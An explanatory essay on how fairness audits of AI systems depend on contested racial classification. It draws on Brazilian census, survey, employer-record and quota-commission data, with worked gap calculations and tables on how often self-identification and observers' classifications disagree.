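# Auditing AI systems for group harms when the group categories are contested

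## What is an audit for group harm, and why are the groups disputed?

An audit for group harm compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. The system might screen job applicants, score defendants, read medical scans or generate pictures. The auditor sorts the people the system affects into groups, computes the same statistic for each group, and looks for a group that gets worse errors, outcomes or portrayals than another. Most of the technical literature is about the statistic, but the auditor has to sort people first, and two careful auditors can sort the same people differently by race or skin colour.

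A Brazilian warehouse worker in 2015 might tick pardo on the census form, one of five official categories and usually translated as "brown". His employer's records might list him as branco, or white, because someone in the personnel office entered that after looking at the photograph in his file. On a skin-tone chart, he might fall near the middle. If a hiring system wrongly rejects him for a better job, the auditor has to decide whether to count the error under pardo applicants or white applicants.

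He is hypothetical, but many real people are like him. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, linked employers' records to self-declared race for about 330,000 Brazilian workers who had run for political office, and measured skin tone from their official candidate photographs. Workers who called themselves pardo but whose employers recorded them as white made up almost 15% of the yearly observations. Their average skin tone was within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average for the whole sample.

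### Rates and gaps

Suppose a system gives each person a yes or a no. Write Ŷ = 1 for a yes, Y = 1 if yes was the right answer, and A for the person's group. Audits mostly rely on these rates, computed separately for each group a:

- Selection rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a): the share of the group that gets a yes.
- False positive rate, Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a): among people who should get a no, the share that gets a yes.
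- False negative rate, Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a): among people who should get a yes, the share that gets a no.

Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person being assessed depends on what a positive prediction means. In hiring, a false negative means a qualified person is turned away, but in a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, a false positive means someone who would not have reoffended is flagged anyway.

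A gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates, or sometimes the ratio. If the system rejects 18 of 100 qualified pardo applicants and 10 of 100 qualified white ones, the gap in false negative rates is 18% − 10% = 8 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.8. Suppose the warehouse worker is one of those 18, and the auditor uses the employer's record, which lists him as white. The system has then rejected 17 of 99 pardo applicants and 11 of 101 white ones, and the gap falls to about 6.3 points even though the system's decisions are the same.

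With more than two groups, an auditor needs a rule for which pair to compare. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, subtracts the lowest rate from the highest among groups with at least 25 people in the test data. The cut-off prevents a handful of people from producing an extreme rate, but it can also exclude small groups, so the choice of categories affects whose rates are compared.

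Some researchers think a fair system should have equal rates across groups. "Demographic parity" means equal selection rates, and "equality of odds" means equal false positive and false negative rates. An auditor doesn't have to adopt either target. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish such targets from disaggregated analysis, which reports results group by group. An auditor who finds a gap this way still needs an argument about whether it is unfair, and why.

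All of these formulas include A. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) complain that researchers have studied the formulas closely but given little attention to how anyone assigns A. Their example is the audit that made the field famous, in which ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The journalists took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the office had decided each person's race. He did not know, so the most debated gap in the field is between groups formed by an unknown method. Police records of race can be based on what the person says, on other state records, or on what an officer sees, and practice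 varies from place to place.

### What the race column records

An auditor usually cares about a concept that isn't recorded in the file, such as exposure to racism or the chance that a camera works poorly on dark skin. The file holds a variable, which may be a tick on a form, a clerk's entry or a number, and the auditor has to argue that it is a decent stand-in for the concept. Audits draw on five kinds of variable, and the warehouse worker could get a different result with each.

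*Self-identification* is the category a person chooses. That choice still depends on how the question is asked, since people can answer an open question in their own terms, but a form limits them to the categories it lists.

*Observer classification* is the category that someone else assigns to a person, such as an employer, a survey interviewer or an annotator paid to label photographs. *Shades of Race* (2016), a study of how people sort daters' photographs by race, found that the share of photographs in each category varied with the observer's own gender and race. An observer who has only a photograph also has less information than one who has heard the person's accent or read their surname.

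An *official category* is one that a state fixes for its census or its laws. This determines which answers are permitted, but not who chooses among them. Brazil's law on reserved posts in federal hiring, *Lei No 15.142 de 3 de junho de 2025* (Imprensa Nacional, 2025), defines a preto or pardo person as one who self-declares as such under the census question. Brazilian employers, however, spent years classifying workers by appearance, using the same census list. The human-resources managers whom Sant’Anna and colleagues interviewed said that firms rarely asked workers, and commonly went by the hiring photograph or asked the worker's manager. *Lei no 14.553* (2023) now requires such records to use workers' own classification, so the warehouse worker's mismatch occurs mainly in older files, which auditors often use.

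A *phenotype measure* is a rating or instrument reading of a visible trait, most often skin colour. It need not involve racial categories, and Hanna and colleagues warn against treating it as if it were race. The worker's position on the chart is a fact about his skin, but people decide which shades count as brown or white.

*Proxy classification* infers a category from other data, such as surname and address. Organisations use it when they have nothing better. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports that too few LinkedIn members had answered the company's self-identification survey to support an audit, and that those who had answered were not a random sample. The data can also be behavioural. Facebook once sorted American users by "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they engaged with, and its representatives said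 this was not the same as race. ProPublica showed that advertisers could use it to keep housing advertisements away from Black, Hispanic and Asian users, which suggests that the distinction made little difference to the people excluded.

Race can also mean *reflected race*, which is how people think others see them. Jones, Truman and colleagues (2008), in *Using “Socially Assigned Race” to Probe White Advantages in Health Status*, measured it with the question "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" They reasoned that a sales clerk, a police officer or a judge acts on a quick classification without first asking about ancestry. If racism works through that classification, a study of racism should try to record it.

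In a survey of 34,775 adults in seven US states and the District of Columbia, more than 96% of people who identified as white or as Black said that others saw them the same way. But 27% of those who identified as Hispanic and 48% of those who identified as American Indian said that others usually took them for white. After adjustment for age, education and language, Hispanic respondents whom others saw as white were 8.7 percentage points more likely to report very good or excellent health than those whom others saw as Hispanic. The corresponding difference for American Indians was 15.4 points.

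Jones and colleagues also report that people whom others see as white have much the same health however they identify. I would put less weight on that finding if the samples stay this small. The relevant group included only 146 American Indian respondents, and their remaining difference of 5.8 points from white respondents was too imprecise to be evidence either way. The survey also can't rule out that health and being seen as white share a cause, such as income. It does establish that two reasonable race questions can divide the same people quite differently. State health surveys have kept the question about how others see respondents, and NCDHHS's *2021 BRFSS Survey Results* give the answers of 3,975 people in North Carolina.

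### When two records disagree

Hanna and colleagues argue that differing records of a person's race, like the worker's two entries, can both be accurate. They build on Roth's *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016), which distinguishes identity, self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and ancestry. These variables are correlated but distinct, although all of them are called "race". For example, a man can describe himself as pardo while his manager sees him as white, and accurate records of the two would differ.

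Sant’Anna and colleagues put the point in a small model. Let g stand for whoever does the classifying, either the worker or the employer. Each combines a set of cues Z into a score,

a_g = A_g(Z_g) + u_g,

and chooses "non-white" if the score reaches a threshold τ_g. The worker knows his grandparents; the employer sees a photograph and a school certificate. So the cues Z differ. The two may also weigh the same cue differently (the function A), or draw the line in different places (the threshold τ). Any of these can produce a disagreement without anyone making an error. Only u, the noise term, covers slips and inattention.

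Their data offer some evidence about how much of the real disagreement is u. The worker and the employer differ on white versus non-white in about 28% of observations, compared with 2% for gender, and they take this contrast as a sign that employers were not simply careless. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the work card that a new employee had to present stated gender but had no field for race. A clerk could copy the gender from the card but had to fill in race without it. Better evidence is that the disagreements cluster among workers with intermediate skin tones, since random typing errors would affect all workers equally.

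A disputed label is therefore a different problem from a missing one. Tomar tests what happens to an audit when labels are hidden, and can score the results against a complete set of survey answers, the "oracle" labels, used as the truth. The warehouse worker's record has an entry in every field, but the auditor still has to decide which one answers the question at hand.

### What the disputes are about

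People may object to an audit's groups for different reasons. Sometimes they dispute which categories exist. American census officials, for example, counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroons" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and dropped it again in 1930. In 1977 the federal government set a standard list of five groups. The 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, and let people choose more than one race.

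These decisions carry over into audits. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, includes an income-prediction test with 1,716 people listed as Black, 1,569 as "Two or more" and 4,541 as "Some other race". A gap for the last group would be hard to interpret, because its members are grouped together for not fitting the other boxes.

Benthall and Haynes would go further and stop using the official list. They propose that an algorithm identify groups from patterns of segregation in where people live and whom they know, and that fairness corrections then apply to those groups. Auditors would no longer lend authority to categories that, in their view, exist to rank people. Hanna and colleagues reply that race has effects because people believe in it and act on it, so an auditor who replaces it with something race-like may stop measuring what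 causes the harm. They add that readers would take the new groups for races anyway, and that groups derived from housing may mean little in court. Their reply seems right for an audit of discrimination, but it is weaker where the harm operates through neighbourhoods.

In other disputes, people accept the list of categories but disagree about where a boundary lies. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian and therefore not white. Three months later, in 1923, it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, ruling that he was not white even though it accepted that he was Caucasian. The Court had changed its test for who was white while the wording of the statute stayed the same. Under the "one-drop rule", any traceable African ancestry made an American Black. Brazil has never had such a rule, which is one reason a Brazilian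 and an American auditor could assign the people in the same photographs to different racial categories.

People also dispute who should assign a person to a group. Until 1960, census interviewers in the United States judged a person's race by looking; from that year, the census asked people to identify themselves. Such a change can move people between groups even if every category keeps its name. In Brazil, universities and public employers with racial quotas may have a panel check a candidate's declared race against the candidate's appearance.

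The warehouse worker and his employer agree on the list of categories, since both chose from the same five in the census. They may draw the line between pardo and branco in different places, or only one of them may be entitled to draw it. An American auditor who used the US census categories would also put the list itself in dispute, because it has no pardo category and the worker might well be counted as "Some other race".

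## How often do Brazilians' self-identification and others' classification disagree?

The warehouse worker and his employer both use the categories from the Brazilian census. IBGE, the national statistics agency, offers five answers: branco, pardo, preto (black), amarelo (literally "yellow", for people of Asian descent) and indígena. IBGE's *2022 Census* puts pardos at 45.3% of the population, brancos at 43.5% and pretos at 10.2%. In 2010 brancos were the largest group, at 47.7%.

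*Multiracial versus collective black categories* (Bailey and Telles, 2006) traces the list of census categories to 1940, except for indígena, which IBGE added in 1991. Eight of the eleven censuses between 1872 and 2000 included a question on colour or race. The 1970 census, taken under military rule, omitted it, partly on the argument that Brazil had no race problem and so no reason to ask. Academics and activists got the question restored for 1980.

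The official method has been self-identification since 1950, but one member of the household usually answers for everyone. According to IBGE's *Identificação étnico-racial da população, por sexo e idade*, that person gives their own colour or race and says how they think the others identify. Telles (2001), in *Racial Ambiguity among the Brazilian Population*, adds that census interviewers sometimes fill in the answer themselves, because they feel awkward asking or think they already know. So the official count of self-identified pardos includes an unknown number of people whom someone else classified.

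### Pardo, moreno and negro

Few Brazilians use the word pardo when they describe their colour in their own words. In April 1995 the polling firm Datafolha asked a national sample of city dwellers to name their colour, then read them the census list. Before hearing the list, 42.0% said branco, 31.3% moreno, 6.4% pardo, 4.7% preto and 2.9% negro. Of those who then picked pardo from the list, 61% had first called themselves moreno.

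Moreno means something like "brownish", and people use it for a light-skinned person with dark hair, a person of mixed ancestry, or a dark-skinned person. It can also play down differences, as when residents of one Rio neighbourhood told an ethnographer, "We are all morenos around here". About 13% of the people who picked branco (white) from the list had also called themselves moreno, as had 38% of those who picked preto (black).

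Marvin Harris and fellow anthropologists wanted the census to offer moreno because they believed people have a right to describe themselves in terms they recognise. When they replaced pardo with moreno in one small town, the share of residents in the middle category rose from 32% to 63%. Telles objected that the word is so broad that it includes people whom Brazilians treat as white, which would make racial inequality very hard to measure. The 1995 answers support his objection, since nearly a quarter of the self-described morenos picked branco from the census list.

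Black activists use a wider category, negro, for pretos and pardos together, because the two groups have similar incomes and schooling and both do much worse than brancos. In their view, counting shades separately hides that divide and makes it harder for people to organise against it. In the 1990s, a federal human rights programme advised IBGE to adopt the term, but IBGE kept its own categories, largely because people in pre-tests understood them better and answered more precisely.

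Another problem with a two-way question, according to Bailey and Telles, is that many pardos might choose branco over negro. In 1995, about 82% of the people who called themselves negro picked preto, the darkest category, from the list, and only 18% picked pardo. The term negro was also more common among the better educated, while moreno was more common among people with little schooling.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute over terms. Anyone with census answers can add pretos and pardos together and call the total negro, as researchers have done for decades. But if the data record people only as moreno, an auditor has to ask them again to sort them into census categories.

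### Interviewers in 1995

The Datafolha interviewers also classified each respondent, before asking any questions and without the respondent's knowledge. Most interviewers were white and had at least some college education. Telles compared their classifications with the respondents' own in a cross-classification table, which sorts the same people both ways without treating either classification as the true one. The figures are percentages of the whole sample, leaving out the few people in the other two categories.

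| Self-identification | Interviewer: branco | Interviewer: pardo | Interviewer: preto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branco | 48.9 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 55.4 |
| Pardo | 6.2 | 22.5 | 2.7 | 31.4 |
| Preto | 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| All respondents | 55.4 | 33.9 | 10.7 | 100 |

Respondents and interviewers chose the same category in 79.1% of cases, the sum of the table's diagonal. Agreement was 88% for people who called themselves branco, 72% for pardo and 58% for preto. Interviewers who disagreed with a self-identified preto nearly always chose pardo. Across the whole sample, interviewers chose a lighter category than the respondent did in 11.7% of cases and a darker one in 9.2%.

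All of that imbalance arises between pardo and preto. Disagreements over who is branco cancel out, because interviewers moved 6.5% of the sample into the category and 6.5% out of it. Both methods therefore give the same share of brancos, 55.4%, although they disagree about 13% of the individuals. An auditor who checked only that two data sources had matching totals would miss these disagreements.

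Telles concludes that classification is most ambiguous at the dark end of the color spectrum, which is true when disagreement is measured as a share of each group. But more people are classified inconsistently between branco and pardo (12.4% of the sample) than between pardo and preto (7.9%). Pooling pretos and pardos removes the second kind of disagreement and lowers the total from 21% to 13%. An auditor who reports pretos separately will have a group in which interviewers would have classified four in ten people differently.

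Agreement also varied with schooling, sex, age and place. Telles used regressions to predict agreement for a 35-year-old, with results from about 20% to nearly 100%, highest for educated brancos in mostly white cities. For brancos who had not finished primary school, predicted agreement was about 85% in a city like São Paulo, where about 70% of people were white, and 65% in one like Salvador, where about 20% were.

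The lowest prediction, 20%, is for women who called themselves preta and had finished secondary school. That figure is weak evidence because only about 28 of the 595 self-identified pretos had that much schooling, and probably around 14 of them were women. The results for pardos are firmer evidence of the same tendency. In a city like São Paulo, interviewers classed about 40% of the most educated pardos as branco. They classed about 15% of the least educated pardos as preto, but almost none of those with more than minimal schooling.

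Telles suggests that interviewers avoided calling educated women preta for fear of offending them. But the respondents never learned how interviewers had classified them, so this fear does not easily explain the avoidance. Perhaps interviewers avoided the word out of habit, even in private, or perhaps the women's clothes and speech affected how interviewers perceived their color.

### Employers from 2003 to 2015

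A survey interviewer has little at stake in classifying someone's race, whereas an employer goes on to set that person's pay. Sant'Anna and colleagues assembled data on political candidates that cover 1.5 million yearly records of private-sector jobs. Candidates identified their own race on the form they filed to run for office. To measure skin tone, software picked out the skin in each official photograph, averaged its main colours and kept only the lightness of the result.

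The sample is unusual because it consists of people who ran for office, but most are not full-time politicians. About 90% of candidates run for a town council, which is a part-time post, and only about 15% win. They have similar earnings and schooling to other formal workers, though 75% of those in the sample are men, compared with 62% of the rest of the workforce. Their declared race is also public, so their employers could have looked it up.

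The next table shows the percentage of each self-identified group that observers put in each category. The first figure in each cell is for the 1995 interviewers and the second is for the employers.

| Self-identification | Observer: branco | Observer: pardo | Observer: preto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branco | 88 / 82 | 11 / 17 | 1 / 1 |
| Pardo | 20 / 43 | 72 / 52 | 9 / 5 |
| Preto | 2 / 28 | 39 / 40 | 58 / 32 |

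Employers disagreed with workers' self-identification far more often than interviewers did with respondents', and mostly toward branco. They recorded 40% of self-identified pardos and pretos as branco, and 18% of self-identified brancos as pardo or preto. Skin tone doesn't explain this direction, since the workers they reclassified as branco were on average 0.3 standard deviations darker than the brancos they reclassified as pardo or preto.

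Employers and workers agree on whether the worker is white or non-white in 72% of records. That figure overstates how well their classifications match, because labels assigned at random in the same proportions would agree 51% of the time. The employers are therefore less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By the same calculation, the interviewers of 1995 were about three quarters of the way.

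Employers also disagree with one another. Among political candidates who changed jobs from one year to the next, one employer recorded 23% as white and the other recorded them as non-white. The rate is the same across the whole formal workforce, with nearly 34 million job changes, so this disagreement is not limited to candidates. Sant'Anna and colleagues could not check whether the gap between self-identification and employers' classification is also similar in the wider workforce, because they had self-identification only for candidates.

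To find out how much of the record depends on the workplace, they fitted a model to the full national data:

y_it = α_i + ψ_j + X_it β + ε_it

Here y is 1 if the employer records worker i as non-white in year t. α is the part of the classification that stays with the worker from job to job, ψ is establishment j's tendency to record people as non-white, X contains age and year (whose effects can differ by schooling), and ε is the rest. The model can separate α from ψ because some people change jobs. If one firm records a woman as parda and her next firm records her as branca, and the records of colleagues who make the same move change in the same way, the model attributes the change to the firms.

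The establishment explains 29.6% of the variation in workers' recorded race, and the worker explains 47.2%. With a correction for the small number of moves between some firms, the shares are 25.5% and 30.8%. The establishment's share would be zero if race were a fixed trait that every employer recorded the same way. Part of that share is probably regional. Comparing workers of the same age, sex, schooling and measured skin tone, the researchers found that employers in the South were 58 percentage points less likely than those in the North to record someone as non-white.

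They also estimated what they call a "race function", a regression that predicts the employer's entry from the worker's characteristics. A worker whose skin is one standard deviation darker is 11 percentage points more likely to have a non-white entry. But employers recorded about 20% of the lightest workers as non-white and more than 30% of the darkest as white.

Employers were also 10 percentage points more likely to record university-educated workers as white than workers with the same skin tone who had not reached high school. Brazilians have long had a saying for this, "money whitens". The difference shrinks to about 3 points among workers in the same occupation at the same establishment, and to 1.4 points among those who also identify their race the same way.

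It shrinks that far partly because educated workers whiten their own classification. At equal skin tone, the university-educated were 16 points less likely to declare themselves pardo or preto, a larger shift than in employers' records. Schooling therefore shifts both classifications in the same direction and explains less of the disagreement between them than the 10-point figure suggests. In 1995, by contrast, Telles had found that interviewers did most of the whitening.

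"Equal skin tone" here means equal in the photographs, about half of which are in greyscale. When the researchers corrected for noise in the photographs, the measured effect of skin tone on the employer's entry more than doubled. If educated workers are also somewhat lighter than their photographs indicate, skin tone accounts for some of the 10 points.

### Darker identification since 2010

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilians who changed racial category moved towards white. Bailey and Telles report a study by Charles Wood that followed birth cohorts from the 1950 census to the 1980 census. After allowing for deaths, Wood estimated that 41% of preta women and 37% of preto men had moved to a lighter category.

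The movement has since reversed. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* (Freeman, Telles and Goldberg, 2024) uses six national surveys conducted between 2010 and 2023, with 8,804 respondents in all. Respondents gave their own racial category, and interviewers rated each respondent's face against a palette of eleven tones without showing it to them. The researchers then compared how people with the same rated skin colour identified in different years, holding age, schooling, wealth and region constant.

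Among people with medium skin, the predicted share who identified as preto or negro rose from 8% to 31%, and the share who identified as branco fell from 23% to under 7%. Among people with dark skin, the share who identified as preto or negro rose from 56% to 74%. Among people with light skin, the share who identified as pardo rose from 22% to 38%, but much of that rise came from interviewers rating more people as light in the later surveys. With the distribution of ratings held at its 2023 level, the share rises only from 30% to 35%. The same adjustment barely changes the results for medium and dark skin.

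Each survey interviewed different people, so the data can't show which individuals changed their minds. Freeman and colleagues suggest two explanations: a growing Black consciousness and racial quotas, which Congress required at federal universities from 2012 and in federal hiring from 2014. Quotas seem the weaker explanation for the largest shift, because they cover both pardos and pretos, so switching between the two doesn't make anyone eligible. The trend also differed little by schooling, although quotas at universities and in the civil service matter most to the educated.

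This drift may explain some of the disagreement with employers' records, because candidates stated their race between 2014 and 2024, while the job records run from 2003 to 2015. Someone recorded as branco in 2006 who declared himself pardo in 2020 might have agreed with his employer in 2006. Sant'Anna and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at jobs in 2015 held by people who ran in 2014 or 2016. Disagreement stayed at about 27% of those records, and they describe the pattern as virtually unchanged.

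That is true of the total amount of disagreement but not of its direction. In the full sample, the share of records in which employers classified workers as lighter than the workers classified themselves is 8.1 percentage points higher than the share in which employers classified them as darker. In the matched years, the gap is 4.6 points. Close to half of the apparent whitening by employers may therefore come from workers who later changed how they identify, though the matched sample is much smaller, at 48,000 records.

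### Is the disagreement only recording noise?

Careless data entry does not appear to be the main cause of the 28% mismatch in personnel records. If it were, firms with better records should have a lower rate, but the rate is still about 28% in firms with human-resources staff. It is also about 28% after the researchers drop every firm that gave all its workers the same race.

Random recording errors should also average out over many records. Sant'Anna and colleagues compared self-identification first with a single employer record and then with the average of all of a worker's records, using one random half of the records to correct for errors in the other. If employers were only miscopying the worker's own answer, the corrected relationship should be close to one-to-one, but it rises from 0.45 to 0.66. Recording errors therefore account for some of the disagreement, and perhaps for more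 than this suggests. Firms fill in each year's return from a staff register, so a single mistake can appear in both halves of the records, where the correction can't remove it.

Their tables allow another check without that weakness. If every employer started from the worker's own category and got it wrong independently, at the observed rates of 40% for non-whites and 18% for brancos, two successive employers would disagree about 38% of the time. They actually disagree 23% of the time. Employers evidently share some basis for classification that the worker's own answer doesn't reflect, perhaps the worker's appearance or a regional habit. The new firm could hardly have copied the entry from the worker's papers, since the work card didn't show race.

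The worker's own answer can also change. Among candidates who ran more than once between 2014 and 2024, 16% of declarations switched between white and non-white from one election to the next.

These checks can't rule out a fixed habit in the personnel office. If a manager enters branco for everyone without looking at anybody, the model would count that consistent error as part of the establishment's effect. Establishments that record their whole staff as branco employ less than 8% of workers, so this extreme form of the habit is uncommon. A milder form, such as entering branco unless someone is unmistakably dark, is hard to distinguish from a real difference in perception. An auditor with old Brazilian employment files should at least check whether the disagreements cluster in a few establishments before treating the race column as a record of how employers saw people.

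## How do Brazil's quota commissions settle disputed classifications?

The warehouse worker and his employer can disagree about his colour for years without anyone having to settle the question, unless he applies for a federal job through the racial quota. Whether he counts as negro (preto or pardo) then determines whether a reserved post goes to him or to the next person on the list.

Rio de Janeiro's state legislature passed the first racial quota law for universities in 2001. *How States Make Race* (Bailey, Fialho and Loveman, 2018) reports that 37 of Brazil's 95 public universities had some form of affirmative action in admissions by 2007. Most racial quotas relied on self-identification, so a candidate who ticked pardo (brown) or preto (black) was eligible. People who were not admitted began to challenge those answers.

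One such dispute followed the 2014 law that reserved 20% of federal posts. After the government published a list of appointments, members of the public searched the Instagram and Facebook accounts of a candidate named Siqueira and sent his photographs to the authorities. Some called him a white fraud. He told NPR, in an interview republished by KNAU (2016), that he had a black grandfather, a grandmother with Indian and white roots, and mostly white relatives on his mother's side. The quota law did not make clear whether candidates qualified by ancestry, which Siqueira cited, or by appearance, which his accusers judged.

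The rules of IFCE, a federal institute in Ceará, cite the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling in ADPF 186 as authority for setting up commissions (IFCE, 2019). In a later ruling, ADC 41, the Court upheld the quota for federal jobs and allowed a secondary check, provided that it respects candidates' dignity and lets them contest the result. The Court is still deciding cases about who qualifies. In November 2026, a majority voted to strike down a Paraíba law that limited racial quotas to public-school students from lower-income households (Carvalho, *Toffoli muda voto e STF tem maioria para derrubar lei que restringe cota racial*, 2026).

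### From the form to the appeal

The federal government standardised the check in *Portaria Normativa nº 4, de 6 de abril de 2018* (Ministério do Planejamento, Desenvolvimento e Gestão, 2018). A candidate declares a colour at registration and separately opts into the quota. The declaration is presumed true, but the candidate must still go before a verification commission after the exams. The commission has five members, who must have attended a workshop on racial equality and should differ in gender, colour and, preferably, place of birth. Their CVs are made public without their names.

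The candidate appears in person, or in exceptional cases by video link, and a camera records the session. Members may consider only the candidate's phenotype, meaning visible physical traits, at the time of the session. They must ignore old photographs, documents and the decisions of earlier commissions, so a commission can reject someone whom an earlier one accepted.

The members then decide by majority, without the candidate present, and write an opinion explaining their decision. If the opinion records a reasonable doubt about the candidate's phenotype, the self-declaration prevails. A rejected candidate can appeal to three new people, who consider the film, the first opinion and the candidate's written argument. Candidates have no further administrative appeal but can still go to court.

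The 2018 ordinance excluded candidates from the whole competition if the commission rejected their self-declared race, even if they had acted in good faith and had high enough marks for an unreserved post. An honest pardo candidate whom three commission members saw as white therefore faced the same exclusion as someone who had lied. The federal prosecution service (MPF) received a complaint in 2018 about the same rule in Federal Police recruitment.

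### The rules in force in 2026

Congress replaced the 2014 law with the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (2025), which reserves 30% of federal posts. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025), which regulates the law, assigns 25% to pretos and pardos, 3% to Indigenous people and 2% to quilombolas, members of communities with presumed Black ancestry and their own history and territory. A candidate whom the commission rejects can now stay in the open competition if their marks are high enough. Fraud is investigated and penalised separately.

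*Instrução Normativa Conjunta MGI/MIR/MPI nº 261, de 27 de junho de 2025* (Ministério da Gestão e da Inovação em Serviços Públicos, 2025) sets out the detailed procedure. Each of the five members now records a judgement on a separate form, without talking to the other members or to the candidate, who may not make an oral defence. A majority still decides, but if both the first commission and the appeal panel vote against the candidate and neither is unanimous, the self-declaration stands.

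The law's definition relies on self-declaration, but the instruction also requires the person to have the matching physical traits. Candidates for a reserved post must therefore still self-identify, but that is no longer enough. The decree also bars evidence of ancestry and any medical, dermatological, genetic or anthropological report. That leaves no obvious place for instrument readings, or for software like the program Sant'Anna and colleagues used to measure skin tone in candidates' photographs.

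Under the decree, reasonable doubt still favours the candidate, and the commission's opinion should explain the doubt. However, the instruction's template for these opinions has no space for reasons or doubts. It has three boxes, for "confirmed", "not confirmed by majority" and "not confirmed unanimously", followed by a printed sentence stating that the decision rested on phenotype alone. A refused candidate therefore learns little that could help with an appeal.

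Ministries were using these rules in 2026. For example, the Ministério da Integração e do Desenvolvimento Regional appointed a commission under all three texts in *Portaria CGGP/MIDR nº 1.726, de 25 de maio de 2026* (2026). The law requires a review of the procedure every two years.

### How the voting rule changes who counts as negro

The decree lets the unified federal exam, which fills posts in many agencies at once, depart from the standard rules. In *O impasse da heteroidentificação* (Lavocat, 2026), João Pedro Campos, a lawyer for refused candidates, says that a majority could refuse a candidate in the exam's first edition, in 2024, but that refusal had to be unanimous in the second, in 2025. Rules also differ between universities. *Os desafios das comissões de heteroidentificação* (Miguel, 2026) compares the University of São Paulo (USP) with the Federal University of ABC (UFABC).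 At USP, five members decide by simple majority over video. At UFABC, three members meet the candidate in person, and one favourable vote is enough.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of possible commission members who would see a candidate as neither preto nor pardo, and suppose that members vote independently. A commission of n people that needs unanimity refuses the candidate with probability qⁿ. A majority of five refuses with probability

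M₅ = q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)².

Under the 2025 federal rule, a refusal stands after an appeal only if both panels vote against the candidate and at least one is unanimous. The probability of this is q⁵M₃ + (M₅ − q⁵)q³, where M₃ = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) is the probability that a majority of a three-member panel votes against the candidate. The table gives the chance of refusal in per cent. The last column assumes every refused candidate appeals, and the other columns cover only the first panel.

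| Members who would refuse (q) | Majority of five (USP) | All five (2025 unified exam) | All three (UFABC) | 2025 federal rule, after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| 50% | 50 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 80% | 94 | 33 | 51 | 61 |

A candidate who divides opinion evenly has a 50% chance of refusal at USP and a 13% chance at UFABC, though both apply the same criterion. Lenient rules also let through candidates whom most members would see as white. If four members in five would see a candidate as white, a commission of five that must be unanimous to refuse still passes that candidate about two times in three. Real appeal panels read the first panel's opinion, so their votes are less independent than in this calculation.

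### What is known about the results

Commissions reject about 10% of the claims they examine, according to *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023). The figure comes from a 2019 news article, so it is only a rough guide. It is plausible given the 1995 survey, in which interviewers saw about 15% of self-identified pardos and pretos as branco. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because quota candidates know that a commission will look at them, and some of those who expect a refusal presumably never apply.

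A rejection rate also can't show how often commissions are wrong. Data on how often two commissions agree about the same candidate would help, but none appears to be public. Zeidan and colleagues found only a few articles on how well commissions work, and all of them dealt with it in passing. Federal commissions now produce five separate votes and a film for each candidate, which could support a proper study, but the rules restrict access to the films and opinions.

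Court cases offer some indirect evidence. Miguel summarises a study of USP by Lucas de Santana Módolo, who counted 103 lawsuits by refused candidates between 2023 and 2025 and analysed 79 of them. USP won 80% of the decisions in 2023. Candidates won 55% in 2024 and none of the five decisions in 2025. Módolo links the 2024 result to publicity about candidates for highly competitive courses and to doubts about assessing people by video. USP still used video in 2025, so the swing seems to reflect the courts' confidence in the procedure as much as the quality of the commissions' decisions. People who sue are also a small and unusual share of refused candidates.

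The most disputed candidates are pardos, especially light-skinned ones who identify as negro. Straightened hair or a shaved head can change how a commission sees them, especially since only their appearance on the day counts. Both studies that Miguel reviews, Módolo's and one of UFABC, warn against treating every refused candidate as a fraud.

### Do quotas change how people identify?

A commission compares a candidate's appearance with the race the candidate declared, but the quota may have influenced that declaration. The economists Francis and Tannuri-Pianto studied this in *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action* (2012). They used student interviews and records from the University of Brasília to compare admissions before and after 2004, when the university reserved 20% of its places for candidates who identified as black. They found that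 the quotas raised the share of black students, and that the candidates who gained places came from poorer families than those who lost them.

Zeidan and colleagues report that Francis and Tannuri-Pianto found the quotas led some applicants to misrepresent their race and some of the darkest-skinned students to start thinking of themselves as black. A single set of application forms can't distinguish the two effects, because applicants tick the same box in either case.

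*Inside the black box* (2015) gets closer to an answer by surveying the same students during college and again afterward, including some who had entered Brasília before the quotas and some who had entered after. The shift from non-black to black, and from lighter to darker categories, persisted. Someone who had lied to get a place would have little reason to repeat the lie to a researcher years later, so the persistence suggests that much of the change was sincere. However, some people may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers, and all of this evidence comes from one selective university.

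Bailey, Fialho and Loveman studied whether people across Brazil had begun to use the state's terms for themselves. They compared large surveys from 1995, before the quotas, and 2008, when many universities had them. Each survey asked people to name their colour in their own words and then to choose from the census list. Using logistic regression, they found that the two answers matched more often in 2008, because more people used census terms in their free answers.

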